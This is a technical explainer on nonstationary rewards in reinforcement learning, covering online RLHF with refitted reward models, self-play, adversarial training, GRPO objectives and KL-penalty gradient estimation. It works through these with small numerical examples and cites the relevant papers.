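# Nonstationary reward in online RLHF, self-play and adversarial training

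## Expected return and three kinds of training in which the reward changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. In the textbook case, the rule that turns behaviour into reward stays the same throughout training. For example, a robot arm that earns a point for every box it lifts on the first day still earns a point for every box on the hundredth.

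In several widely used methods, however, the reward for a given behaviour can change during a run. Researchers call this nonstationary reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models, a second network computes the reward, and developers often retrain that network as the language model improves. In self-play, a game-playing program earns reward by beating copies of itself, which improve as it does. In adversarial training, an attacker learns to make a model fail while the model learns to withstand the attacks.

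A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions. For each situation, or state, it gives every available action a probability. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and its weights are the policy's parameters, usually written θ. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text, though many treatments simplify this by counting the whole answer as one action with one reward. One run through a task is a trajectory, τ, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return, R(τ), in which later rewards may count for less. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the learner's aim as the expected return, which is the average of R(τ) over the randomness in the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's choices.

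J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ comes from running the policy with parameters θ

Writing the average return as a function of θ alone assumes that the parameters determine it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave conditions under which they do, for tasks in which each action is rewarded immediately. In these tasks, the input from the environment, the network's output, and the reward for that input and output can all be random. Expected reward is a "well-defined, deterministic function" of the weights if the inputs are independent of one another and their distribution does not change over time, and neither does the distribution of rewards for a given input and output. Without those conditions, expected reward may depend on the time and on the history of the system. Williams did not require the distribution of the network's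 outputs to stay fixed, and it changes with every update.

### The policy-gradient estimate

A training algorithm has to find out which way to change θ without ever seeing the function J. Policy-gradient methods work it out from samples, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the derivation step by step. The probability of a trajectory is a product. It starts with the probability of the initial state, and each step then contributes two factors: the probability that the policy takes the action it took, and the probability that the environment answers with a particular next state and reward. J(θ) is the sum, over all trajectories, of this probability times the return. To differentiate it, one uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the gradient back into an average over trajectories, and sampling can estimate an average. The logarithm also breaks the product into a sum. The environment's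 terms in that sum have zero gradient because they do not depend on θ. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ. In words: run the policy, then push up the log-probability of each action it took, in proportion to the return. Replacing the expectation with the average over a batch of runs gives the estimator that Williams named REINFORCE.

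The environment's terms that vanish include the one for the rule that sets the reward. That term would not vanish if the rule depended on θ.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so its weight need only include the rewards from that moment on. Leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the estimate's average. The estimate is also unbiased. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines this to mean that its average over batches collected by the current policy equals ∇J(θ), though the estimate from any single batch can differ.

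### Two answers

Suppose a model can give one of two answers to a question. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The policy picks the first with probability p, which is its only parameter. Its expected return is J = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p, a straight line with slope 1 and a maximum at p = 1.

In a hundred tries, a policy at p = 0.1 produces about ten first answers and a policy at p = 0.9 produces about ninety, so their training data differ greatly. REINFORCE weights each rewarded answer by the derivative of log p, which is 1/p, or 10 at p = 0.1 and about 1.11 at p = 0.9. Ten answers with weight 10 and ninety answers with weight 1.11 both add up to about 100, or 1 per try, which is the slope of the line. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) describes this factor, written there as 1/π, as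 a correction for the oversampling of actions that the policy prefers.

The noise does differ. The variance of the estimate from a single try is 9 at p = 0.1 and 0.11 at p = 0.9. In about 35% of batches of ten, the policy at p = 0.1 never produces the first answer, so the estimate is zero. The estimate is therefore less accurate for the weaker policy, although the line is the same for both.

In longer tasks, a change of policy also changes which states the system reaches. For example, a robot that learns to stand up starts collecting data about walking. Sutton and colleagues prove the policy gradient theorem, which handles this for any Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment with fixed transition probabilities and fixed expected rewards. The gradient of performance contains no separate term for the effect of θ on how often each state comes up, because the returns that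 follow each action already include that effect.

The objective therefore changes only if the scoring changes. It is not enough for the data to depend on the learner. If the trainers swapped the two scores halfway through, so that the first answer earned 0 and the second 1, the expected return would become 1 − p. For a policy with p = 0.9, the expected return would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 without a change to the policy's one parameter.

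### RLHF, self-play and adversarial training

RLHF starts from the fact that nobody can write down a reward rule for, say, a good summary, although most people can tell which of two summaries is better. A labeller sees a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and marks the preferred one; the result is a preference pair. A reward model, a network trained on many such pairs, then gives single answers a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

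P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt fits the data equally well but shifts the expected return. A drop in return after a refit may therefore reflect only a new zero point, with the ranking of policies unchanged.

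The policy then trains to raise the score, usually minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π₀, which is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. For a given reward model, Chen and colleagues give a closed form for the best policy, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). In the two-answer example, with an even-odds reference and β = 1, the best p is 0.73 instead of 1. With β = 0.1, it is above 0.9999. As long as π₀ and β stay fixed, the penalty changes where the optimum is but does not make it move over time.

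If developers fit the reward model once and freeze it, the objective stays fixed, as in the two-answer example, even if the reward model poorly reflects what people want. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why many developers refit it. The first reward model learned from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so its scores become unreliable in the high range, where training pushes the policy. Online RLHF, also called iterated RLHF, therefore runs in a loop. As *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes it, each round fits the reward model to the preference data, trains the policy against it, and samples new pairs of answers from the updated policy. The same paper lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA series among the systems that have used the method, citing reports from 2022 to 2024.

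This loop was in use before it was applied to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots while people compared clips, one to two seconds long, of the agents' behaviour. The researchers trained the policy while continually refitting the reward network to the comparisons collected so far. They noted that the learned reward "may be non-stationary" and chose policy-gradient methods partly because these had worked with changing rewards before. They also normalised the scores to zero mean and constant spread, which removes the arbitrary zero point. Kaufmann and colleagues say that periodic updates of the reward model violate the standard algorithms' assumption of a stationary reward, but that those algorithms have still worked with little or no modification. That is good evidence that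 the training produces useful policies, but it doesn't show whether the algorithms were optimising one fixed function.

In self-play, the learner plays a game against current or older copies of itself, so its reward depends on an opponent instead of a human labeller. Most of the theory concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) describes such a game as a function that evaluates pairs of agents, so a policy has an expected return only against a specified opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy "always rock" earns 1 against "always scissors" and −1 against "always paper", with the same parameters both times. Once the opponent is frozen, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and a policy that solves it is a best response to that opponent.

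A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, and any reply to that mixture has an average payoff of zero. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that whether self-play makes steady progress depends on the structure of the game. If the game is roughly transitive (a player who beats the winner of a match also beats its loser), self-play produces a sequence of ever stronger agents. In games with cycles, they write, "there is no longer a clear objective", because it is unclear which opponents the agents should get stronger against.

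Adversarial training, as discussed here, involves two networks that learn during the same run. The attacker writes prompts designed to draw a forbidden answer out of the defender, which is a language model. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives such an answer, and the defender earns reward when it does not. The simplest version fits Chen and colleagues' definition of a two-player zero-sum game, in which a max-player and a min-player, each with its own set of actions, receive opposite rewards in a shared environment. Real training may not be exactly zero-sum, for instance if the defender also earns reward for answering harmless questions well.

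The arithmetic from the two-answer example also applies here. Suppose the attacker has two tricks, A and B, and the defender guards against A with probability p and against B otherwise. The defender earns 1 when its guard matches the trick and 0 otherwise. While the attacker uses only A, the defender's expected return is p. If the defender settles at p = 0.9, B succeeds more often than A, so training moves the attacker to B and the defender's expected return becomes 1 − p. The return falls from 0.9 to 0.1 with the defender's parameters unchanged, this time because of the attacker's training rather than a trainer swapping the scores by hand. At the Nash equilibrium, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability, and the defender's expected return is 0.5.

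In all three setups, if the policy returned to the same parameters later in the run, its expected return would be the same as before, provided the reward model, opponent or attacker was frozen. If that component keeps changing, the expected return could differ, unless the component's state depends only on the current policy and not on earlier stages of the run.

The answer matters because anyone who claims that training maximises reward, or selects the highest-scoring model, assumes that there is a single quantity to maximise. If the same parameters can earn 0.9 early in a run and 0.1 later, "highest-scoring" has no definite meaning unless one specifies which reward is meant.

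## When expected return is a fixed function of the parameters

Expected return can take a second argument that specifies the reward. Let the reward state ψ be everything outside the policy's parameters θ that determines the reward for its behaviour, such as the weights of a reward model or the parameters of an opponent. F(θ, ψ) is then the policy's expected return for fixed ψ. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same form for RLHF, with return as a function of the policy's and the reward model's parameters.

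For any one value of ψ, F is an ordinary function of θ, and the policy-gradient derivation applies to it. Whether one such function covers a whole training run depends on what changes ψ. There are four cases:

1. Nothing changes ψ. Expected return is J(θ) = F(θ, ψ). A frozen reward model works this way, and so does an automatic checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists correct answers, passed tests and valid proofs among the signals for training reasoning models, and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of such models.
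2. A fixed rule sets ψ from the present parameters, so that ψ = g(θ). The reward is then current-dependent.
3. Earlier parameters and samples help to set ψ. The reward is then history-dependent.
4. Somebody changes ψ from outside, for instance on a schedule, whatever the policy does.

When the reward depends only on the policy's current parameters θ, the score for the same answer can change at every update. Expected return is still a fixed function of θ, F(θ, g(θ)), where g(θ) is the reward state. Restoring earlier parameters therefore restores the earlier reward state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this case for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use.

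In this example, the policy again gives the first of two answers with probability p. The first answer earns ψ = 1 − p, so it is worth less the more common it becomes, and the second always earns 0.2. With ψ held fixed, F(p, ψ) = pψ + 0.2(1 − p). Substituting ψ = 1 − p gives (1 − p)(p + 0.2), so a policy with p = 0.5 has an expected return of 0.35 whenever it occurs in the run.

If there is a delay, so that ψ moves only part of the way towards 1 − p after each update, the return is no longer a function of p alone. After the policy has spent a long time at p = 0.1, ψ is close to 0.9, and a jump to p = 0.5 gives a return of about 0.55. After a long time at p = 0.9, ψ is close to 0.1, and a jump to p = 0.5 gives about 0.15. In both cases the return drifts to 0.35 if the policy then stays at p = 0.5. F still gives the right return for each pair (p, ψ).

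If the change comes from outside, expected return is again not a function of θ alone, because it also depends on the date. Unlike with history dependence, the learner has no influence on ψ. If the trainers swap the two scores on the hundredth day, they do so whether p is 0.1 or 0.9.

An opponent needs a separate word, because it leaves the scoring rule alone. In chess, a win earns the same on every day of training, and a stronger opponent changes only what happens on the board after each move. From the learner's side the opponent is part of the environment. An attacker that writes prompts is too, since it changes which prompts come up. F covers these as well as reward models, because ψ can enter either factor in the sum over trajectories:

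F(θ, ψ) = Σ_τ P(τ; θ, ψ) · R(τ; ψ)

A new reward model changes R, the return along a given trajectory, while a new opponent changes P, the probability of that trajectory. If the opponent is a function of θ, its term no longer drops out of the policy-gradient derivation.

### Three questions and how to test them

To test whether expected return is a fixed function of θ, one can save the policy early in the run, restore it later, let the rule that governs ψ operate, and measure the average return again. If the two averages differ by more than sampling noise, expected return is not a fixed function of θ. Agreement at one saved policy is weaker evidence that it is, since the reward state may have happened to be similar both times.

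Even if the function is fixed, the update may not follow its gradient. For ψ = g(θ), the chain rule gives

∇F(θ, g(θ)) = ∂F/∂θ + (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ ∂F/∂ψ

The left side is the full gradient. The first term on the right is the frozen-reward gradient, which ordinary policy-gradient training follows because it treats the rewards in a batch as plain numbers. The remaining term is the omitted term: how much the return changes because ψ responds to θ. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, derive the same split for a score R_θ(x) that depends on θ:

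∇E[R_θ(x)] = E[R_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x)] + E[∇R_θ(x)]

If θ instead affects the return through an opponent, the omitted term is the average of the return times the gradient of the log-probability of the opponent's moves. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives a related sum, with one term for how θ changes the share of time spent in each state and another for how θ changes the expected reward there.

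In the example without a delay, the frozen-reward gradient is ψ − 0.2, or 0.8 − p. The omitted term is −p, so the full gradient is 0.8 − 2p. Expected return peaks at 0.36, when p = 0.4, but training on the frozen-reward gradient continues to p = 0.8, where the return is 0.20. Between those two points, every small update lowers the return, although it would have raised it if ψ had stayed fixed. One can test for this in a real system by changing θ slightly, letting ψ respond, and comparing the measured change in return with the change calculated from the frozen-reward gradient.

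The term is usually left out because it takes too much computation. It requires the derivative of g, and g may be an entire training run. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) runs into the same difficulty in choosing the reward model. It treats RLHF as two nested problems, where the outer step chooses a reward model and the inner step finds the best policy for it. The outer gradient requires the derivative of that best policy with respect to the reward model's weights. The paper identifies no efficient method for computing this derivative, so it optimises a substitute objective. *SAIL* (2024) notes that most online RLHF algorithms ignore the policy's dependence on the reward model during reward learning, and that the original nested problem takes too much computation for large language models.

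The omitted term is zero if ψ is constant or changes independently of θ. It is also zero if ψ responds to θ with a delay, because the current θ does not affect the current ψ. The update is then the exact gradient of F at the current ψ, but it leaves out the effect of the current θ on later values of ψ.

The third question is whether the optimum moves. A fixed function has a fixed maximum. For a current-dependent reward, the policy at that maximum is the performative optimum, here p = 0.4. If there is no fixed function, one can freeze ψ as it was at two moments in the run and compare the best policy for each. In the delayed example, the best policy is p = 1 while ψ is above 0.2 and p = 0 once ψ falls below 0.2.

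The comparison has to be between policies, because adding a constant to all scores shifts every return without moving the optimum. The constant also drops out of the expected gradient, so the expected update doesn't change. Swapping the two scores, by contrast, moves the optimum from p = 1 to p = 0. Refitting a reward model can also move the optimum. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the best policy under a learned reward generally differs from the best policy under the human reward that the model approximates.

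### Rewards that contain the policy's own probabilities

The KL penalty in RLHF is a case where the reward depends on θ and the frozen-reward gradient is still exact. Developers commonly apply the penalty answer by answer, so that answer y to prompt x earns

r(x, y) − β log[π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The reward formula includes the current policy's probability, so the reward for the same answer changes with every update. Its average over the policy's answers, however, is the penalised objective given earlier, which is a fixed function of θ. Korbak and colleagues show that the omitted term, −β E[∇log π_θ], is zero. The expectation is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the derivatives of the log probabilities with respect to p are 1/p and −1/(1 − p), so their average is p · 1/p − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 0.

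This result holds only if the code treats the penalty as a number in the reward and does not differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes a common alternative, in which the software estimates the KL divergence from samples and differentiates the estimate directly. With the plain log-ratio estimate, this computes only the term that averages to zero and omits the term that gives the gradient of the KL divergence, so the penalty only adds noise. In the paper's small tabular experiment, which was meant to bring a policy closer to a reference, the divergence grew over time under this update.

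A second popular estimate adds π₀/π − 1 to the log-ratio to reduce variance. Differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀). The two divergences have the same minimum on their own, but when the objective also includes a reward, training converges to a different policy. Tang and Munos say that such problems may affect several open-source RLHF projects. Checking whether an update is exact therefore requires reading the code as well as the formula.

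The omitted term does not always vanish. Korbak and colleagues consider a method for making a policy match a target distribution, in which each output x earns a reward of P(x)/π_θ(x), where P(x) is its target weight. Suppose there are two answers, with weights 3 and 1, and the policy gives the first with probability p. At p = 0.5 they earn 6 and 2, which average 4. At p = 0.75 both earn 4. The average is 4 for every p because the policy's probabilities cancel. The full gradient is therefore zero everywhere, but the frozen-reward gradient moves p from 0.5 to 0.75, where the answers occur in the target ratio of 3 to 1. Training thus matches the target without raising expected return. Similarly, the win rate in self-play against an identical copy is always one half.

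### Group-normalised rewards

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method for training reasoning models, has the policy produce a group of M answers to each question, and a checker marks each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer gets less weight when more of the group is correct, so its weight falls as the policy improves, even though the checker never changes.

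The weights within a group add up to zero, so the average normalised reward is zero for every policy and training cannot raise it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, in the idealised case of very large groups, the expected update is instead the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly. Plain REINFORCE with the checker's marks follows the gradient of p. Rejection sampling, which discards the wrong answers and trains on the average of the correct ones, follows the gradient of roughly log p.

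All three functions increase with p, but their slopes differ. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 3.33 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 but only 2 at p = 0.5, so GRPO gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest questions. The slope of log p is 10 at p = 0.1, 2 at p = 0.5 and 1.11 at p = 0.9, which gives more weight to hard questions. The slope for REINFORCE is 1 everywhere.

Davis and Recht's proof looks at one answer at a time. Suppose s of the other M − 1 answers in the group are correct. This answer then has weight b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong, and its expected contribution to the update is (b_s − a_s)∇p. Averaging over the possible values of s gives

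expected update = ∇p · Σ_s (b_s − a_s) · C(M − 1, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(M − 1 − s)

where C(M − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose which s answers are correct. The sum is a polynomial in p, so it is the derivative of some function of p, and the update is the gradient of that function. For groups of two, leaving aside the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, both differences b_s − a_s are 1 and the sum is 1. With pairs of answers, then, GRPO and REINFORCE have the same objective, and the arcsine appears only as groups grow.

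If the policy is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, all these objectives have the same optimum. Otherwise, they can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and a second policy answers the first question correctly 95% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The second policy has the higher average success rate (0.525 against 0.5) and the higher arcsine score, but the first has the higher average logarithm. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to p itself. Their result covers right-or-wrong rewards and answers drawn from the current policy, so it does not extend to a reward model that developers keep refitting.

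### Updates that are the gradient of no function

GRPO's update is the gradient of a function other than the expected return, but some updates are not the gradient of any function. An update rule assigns a vector U(θ) to every θ, and its Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂U_i/∂θ_j. If U is the gradient of a smooth function, these entries are that function's second derivatives, which don't depend on the order of differentiation, so the Jacobian is symmetric: ∂U_i/∂θ_j = ∂U_j/∂θ_i. If the Jacobian is asymmetric at even one θ, then U is not the gradient of any smooth function near that θ. Conversely, if U is smooth and its Jacobian is symmetric at every real-valued θ, U is the gradient of some function.

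Nota and Thomas applied this test in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020) to a shortcut that is almost universal in deep reinforcement learning. Many tasks discount later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ as much, with γ slightly below 1. The correct gradient discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the whole contribution of the action at step t by γᵗ. Implementations usually drop this outer factor. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library omitted it, and that only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

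Their counterexample has two states and a fixed reward. In the first state the policy chooses, with probability p₁, to go on to the second state, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state it chooses, with probability p₂, an action that earns 1, and otherwise it earns nothing. Each probability has its own parameter, p₁ = σ(θ₁) and p₂ = σ(θ₂), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The discounted return is γp₁p₂. Without the outer factor, the two components of the update are

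U₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂)  and  U₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ at every point if γ is below 1, so the update U is not the gradient of any function. If it were, adding up the update along a path would give the rise in that function, and every path between the same two points would give the same sum. But with γ = 0.5, on the way from p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 to p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, raising p₁ first and then p₂ gives 0.76, while raising p₂ first gives 0.44.

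The failure is harmless in this example. For γ above zero, the update is the true gradient of the discounted return with its second component divided by γ, as if θ₂ had a higher learning rate, so every small step still raises the return. Replacing θ₂ with the coordinate √γ·θ₂ would make the Jacobian symmetric. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) notes that, in general, the Jacobian of an update field depends on the choice of coordinates and has no geometric meaning of its own. Optimisers that rescale each parameter separately can fail the symmetry test for the same reason while still improving the objective.

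Passing the test means even less when there is only one parameter, because there are no cross-derivatives to compare and every continuous update is the derivative of its own integral. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, one parameter sets the probability p of the same action in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, the action gives a reward of 1 and the alternative gives −1. In the second, the action gives −2 immediately but leads to a reward of 100, while the alternative gives 2 but leads to a reward of −100.

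The discounted return counts only the first reward and equals 2p − 1, and its gradient in θ is 2p(1 − p). Dropping the outer factor adds −4p(1 − p) from the second state's immediate rewards, so the total becomes −2p(1 − p). This is the gradient of −2p and the exact negative of the correct gradient. Training therefore drives p to zero, which is the worst policy with or without discounting. Its undiscounted return is −99, when +99 was possible. The delayed reward of 100 makes the example extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 in longer tasks.

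In one-parameter cases, therefore, the only useful check is to compare the update with the gradient of the expected return. This includes the earlier example of the answer that loses value as it becomes common. Its frozen-reward gradient, 0.8 − p, is the derivative of 0.8p − p²/2, which peaks at p = 0.8 and isn't the expected return.

The theorem has limits that matter for language models. Dropping the outer factor changes nothing if the whole answer counts as one action or if γ = 1. The theorem also doesn't apply while an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) works on one fixed batch of data, because the algorithm is then following the gradient of a substitute objective for that batch. Methods that omit the factor have worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas do not settle why.

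Putting the learner and its opponent into one long parameter vector generally doesn't recover a single objective. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) shows why. In its simplest example, one player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower −xy. The joint gradient is (y, −x), and its Jacobian is not symmetric because the off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1. In the limit of small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance. They return to where they started, so they can't have been descending a single function the whole way. The paper also describes potential games, where the joint Jacobian is symmetric and all the players follow the gradient of one shared function.

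### When the reward state settles quickly

History dependence is a matter of degree. In the delayed-score example, suppose ψ closes 1% of the gap to 1 − p at each step while p rises from 0.1 by 0.001 per step. When p reaches 0.5, ψ is about 0.1 too high and the return is about 0.40. When p comes back down from 0.9 at the same speed, ψ is about 0.1 too low at p = 0.5 and the return is about 0.30. If ψ instead closes 10% of the gap at each step, the two returns are about 0.355 and 0.345. The lag in ψ is the speed of the policy divided by the rate at which ψ catches up. As the lag shrinks, both returns approach 0.35, the value without a delay.

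The theory behind this is two-timescale stochastic approximation, which deals with pairs of noisy update rules that run together at different speeds. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) motivates it with an algorithm that needs the output of a subroutine at every step. The algorithm and subroutine can instead run together, with larger steps for the subroutine, so that it doesn't have to finish each time. The slow variable θ then barely changes while the fast variable ψ adjusts, so ψ stays close to g(θ), the value at which it would settle if θ stopped moving.

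Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, sets out the conditions for the standard result. Put in terms of θ and ψ, they are:

- Small changes in θ or ψ cause proportionately small changes in both average updates.
- The noise averages zero given the past, and its variance grows no faster than the square of the variables' size.
- Both step sizes shrink, slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity and fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number. The policy's step size divided by the reward state's goes to zero.
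- Neither variable runs off to infinity.
- For every fixed θ, ψ has exactly one stable resting point g(θ), which moves in proportion to θ at most.

Under these conditions ψ tracks g(θ) more and more closely. For θ to converge too, its average update with ψ = g(θ) must have a single resting point that attracts θ from every starting point. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a tracking result of this kind for dependent samples. Part of the proof shows that the same waiting time is long enough for the fast variable to come close to its resting point for every value of the slow variable in a bounded region. The proof then repeats the argument period by period.

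Real training seldom fully meets these conditions. Developers often keep step sizes roughly constant, so the lag does not disappear. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) measures the lag as the distance between the fast variable and its resting point for the current slow variable, and finds that the remaining coupling between the two variables is proportional to the ratio of their speeds, as in the example above. Refitting a reward model only between long stretches of policy training is even further from the conditions, because the policy changes while ψ stays fixed. An attacker that trains to its best response after every change in the defender comes much closer to meeting them.

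The requirement of a single resting point is harder to defend. Borkar gives gradient descent on a non-convex function as perhaps the simplest case with several resting points, and neural networks such as reward models are normally trained this way. Where ψ ends up can then depend on where it started, however fast it moves. Borkar's more general theorem allows for this, but it gives a set of possible directions for θ at each point instead of one. Stored data cause a similar problem. If a reward model trains on every comparison since the start of the run, its resting point depends on the old comparisons as well as the current policy, however fast it is fitted.

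Even when all the conditions hold, a fast reward state settles only the first of the three questions. Expected return becomes approximately F(θ, g(θ)), but θ still follows the frozen-reward gradient, evaluated at ψ = g(θ). In the example, a faster ψ makes the policy reach p = 0.8 more reliably, where the return is 0.20, but doesn't bring it closer to the optimum at p = 0.4.

### The examples compared

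For the rows without a fixed function, the last column refers to the best policy for the reward state at the time.

| Example | Is expected return a fixed function of θ? | Is the update its gradient? | Does the optimum move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers with fixed scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| All scores rise by one point mid-run | No | There is no single return function, but the update follows the same gradient throughout | No |
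| The two scores swap mid-run | No | Only of the return under the current scores | Yes, from p = 1 to p = 0 |
| First answer earns 1 − p, second earns 0.2 | Yes, (1 − p)(p + 0.2) | No, it omits −p | No, it stays at 0.4, though training settles at 0.8 |
| The same scores with a delay | No, but nearly if ψ settles fast | Only of F at the current ψ | Yes, if ψ crosses 0.2 |
| KL penalty inside the reward | Yes | Yes, if the code treats the penalty as a plain number | No |
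| Reward P(x)/π(x) | Yes, a constant | No, the full gradient is zero | No, all policies tie |
| GRPO with right-or-wrong marks | Yes, the success rate | No; in large groups it is the gradient of about 2 arcsin √p for each question | No |
| Two-state task without the outer discount | Yes | No, it is the gradient of no function | No |
| One-parameter task without the outer discount | Yes | No, it is the exact negative | No |
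| Two players with losses xy and −xy | No, it depends on the other player | Each player's update is, for the other's current position; the joint update is the gradient of no function | Yes, the better direction for x flips with the sign of y |

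## Reward models refitted on the policy's own outputs

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the online RLHF loop out as an algorithm. Each round has six steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A labeller marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones.
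4. They fit a reward model to these pairs, and may combine it with the reward models from earlier rounds.
5. They choose where the policy starts: at the original model, at the end of the previous round, or somewhere between.
6. They train the policy against the reward model, which stays frozen until the next round.

During step 6, expected return is a fixed function of θ. At the next refit, another function replaces it.

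How often the reward model is refitted varies widely. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares several schedules. Offline RLHF goes through the loop once. Periodic RLHF repeats the loop, after every 25,600 comparisons in the study's experiments, and restarts the training of both the reward model and the policy each time. Online RLHF, a term the study uses more narrowly than usual, makes small updates to both after every 64 comparisons, without ever restarting.

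### Where history enters

The dependence on history is easy to see when every round starts from the original model. The same parameters are then evaluated with a different reward model in each round, so their expected return changes. Part of that change may be only a constant shift in the reward, but the rest is real, so no single function of θ gives the expected return throughout the run. This is true even if the developers keep only the newest preference pairs, because the reward model in round 2 still depends on the policy that ended round 1. Within the round, that reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

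For the reward to depend only on the current policy, developers would have to refit the reward model to convergence after every small policy update, using a large new sample and the same starting weights each time. In practice they relax most of these conditions. When they pool comparisons across rounds, the training data includes comparisons from the first round. When the reward model takes one step per batch from its previous weights, old comparisons still affect it, even if it never trains on them again.

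Off-policy reinforcement learning also stores old rewards, because it reuses experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. It keeps this experience in a replay buffer, where each record contains a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. After a refit, the stored rewards still come from the old reward model. If the buffer holds 900 old records in which an action earned 1 and 100 new ones in which it earned 0, the average reward is 0.9, even though the new reward model gives the action 0. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by training only on fresh experience, which requires far more of it.

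*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the replay buffer and recomputed every stored reward each time the reward model changed. This relabelling substantially improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, in a test with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per variant. With the same number of comparisons, the full method did as well on three locomotion tasks as an agent trained directly on the true reward. A script chose the preferred clips according to that true reward, so the goal stayed fixed while the learned reward changed.

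Relabelling removes only the old rewards. The reward model still trains on old comparisons, and the network that predicts future reward still has weights learned partly from earlier reward models' outputs.

That last network is usually called a critic, but some developers also use the word for a model that judges answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a reward model, which scores the finished answer, from a value critic, which estimates how much reward the current policy can expect from some point in the answer onwards. The value critic's estimates have to change as the policy changes, even under a frozen reward, so a change in them doesn't show that the reward has changed.

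The KL penalty can also depend on the policy's history. The optimum stays in place under this penalty only if the reference policy is fixed, and Asghari and colleagues use a moving one, which they call the anchor. The anchor is a running average of the policy's past parameters, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. Two policies with the same parameters but different pasts have different anchors and receive different penalties, even under the same reward model.

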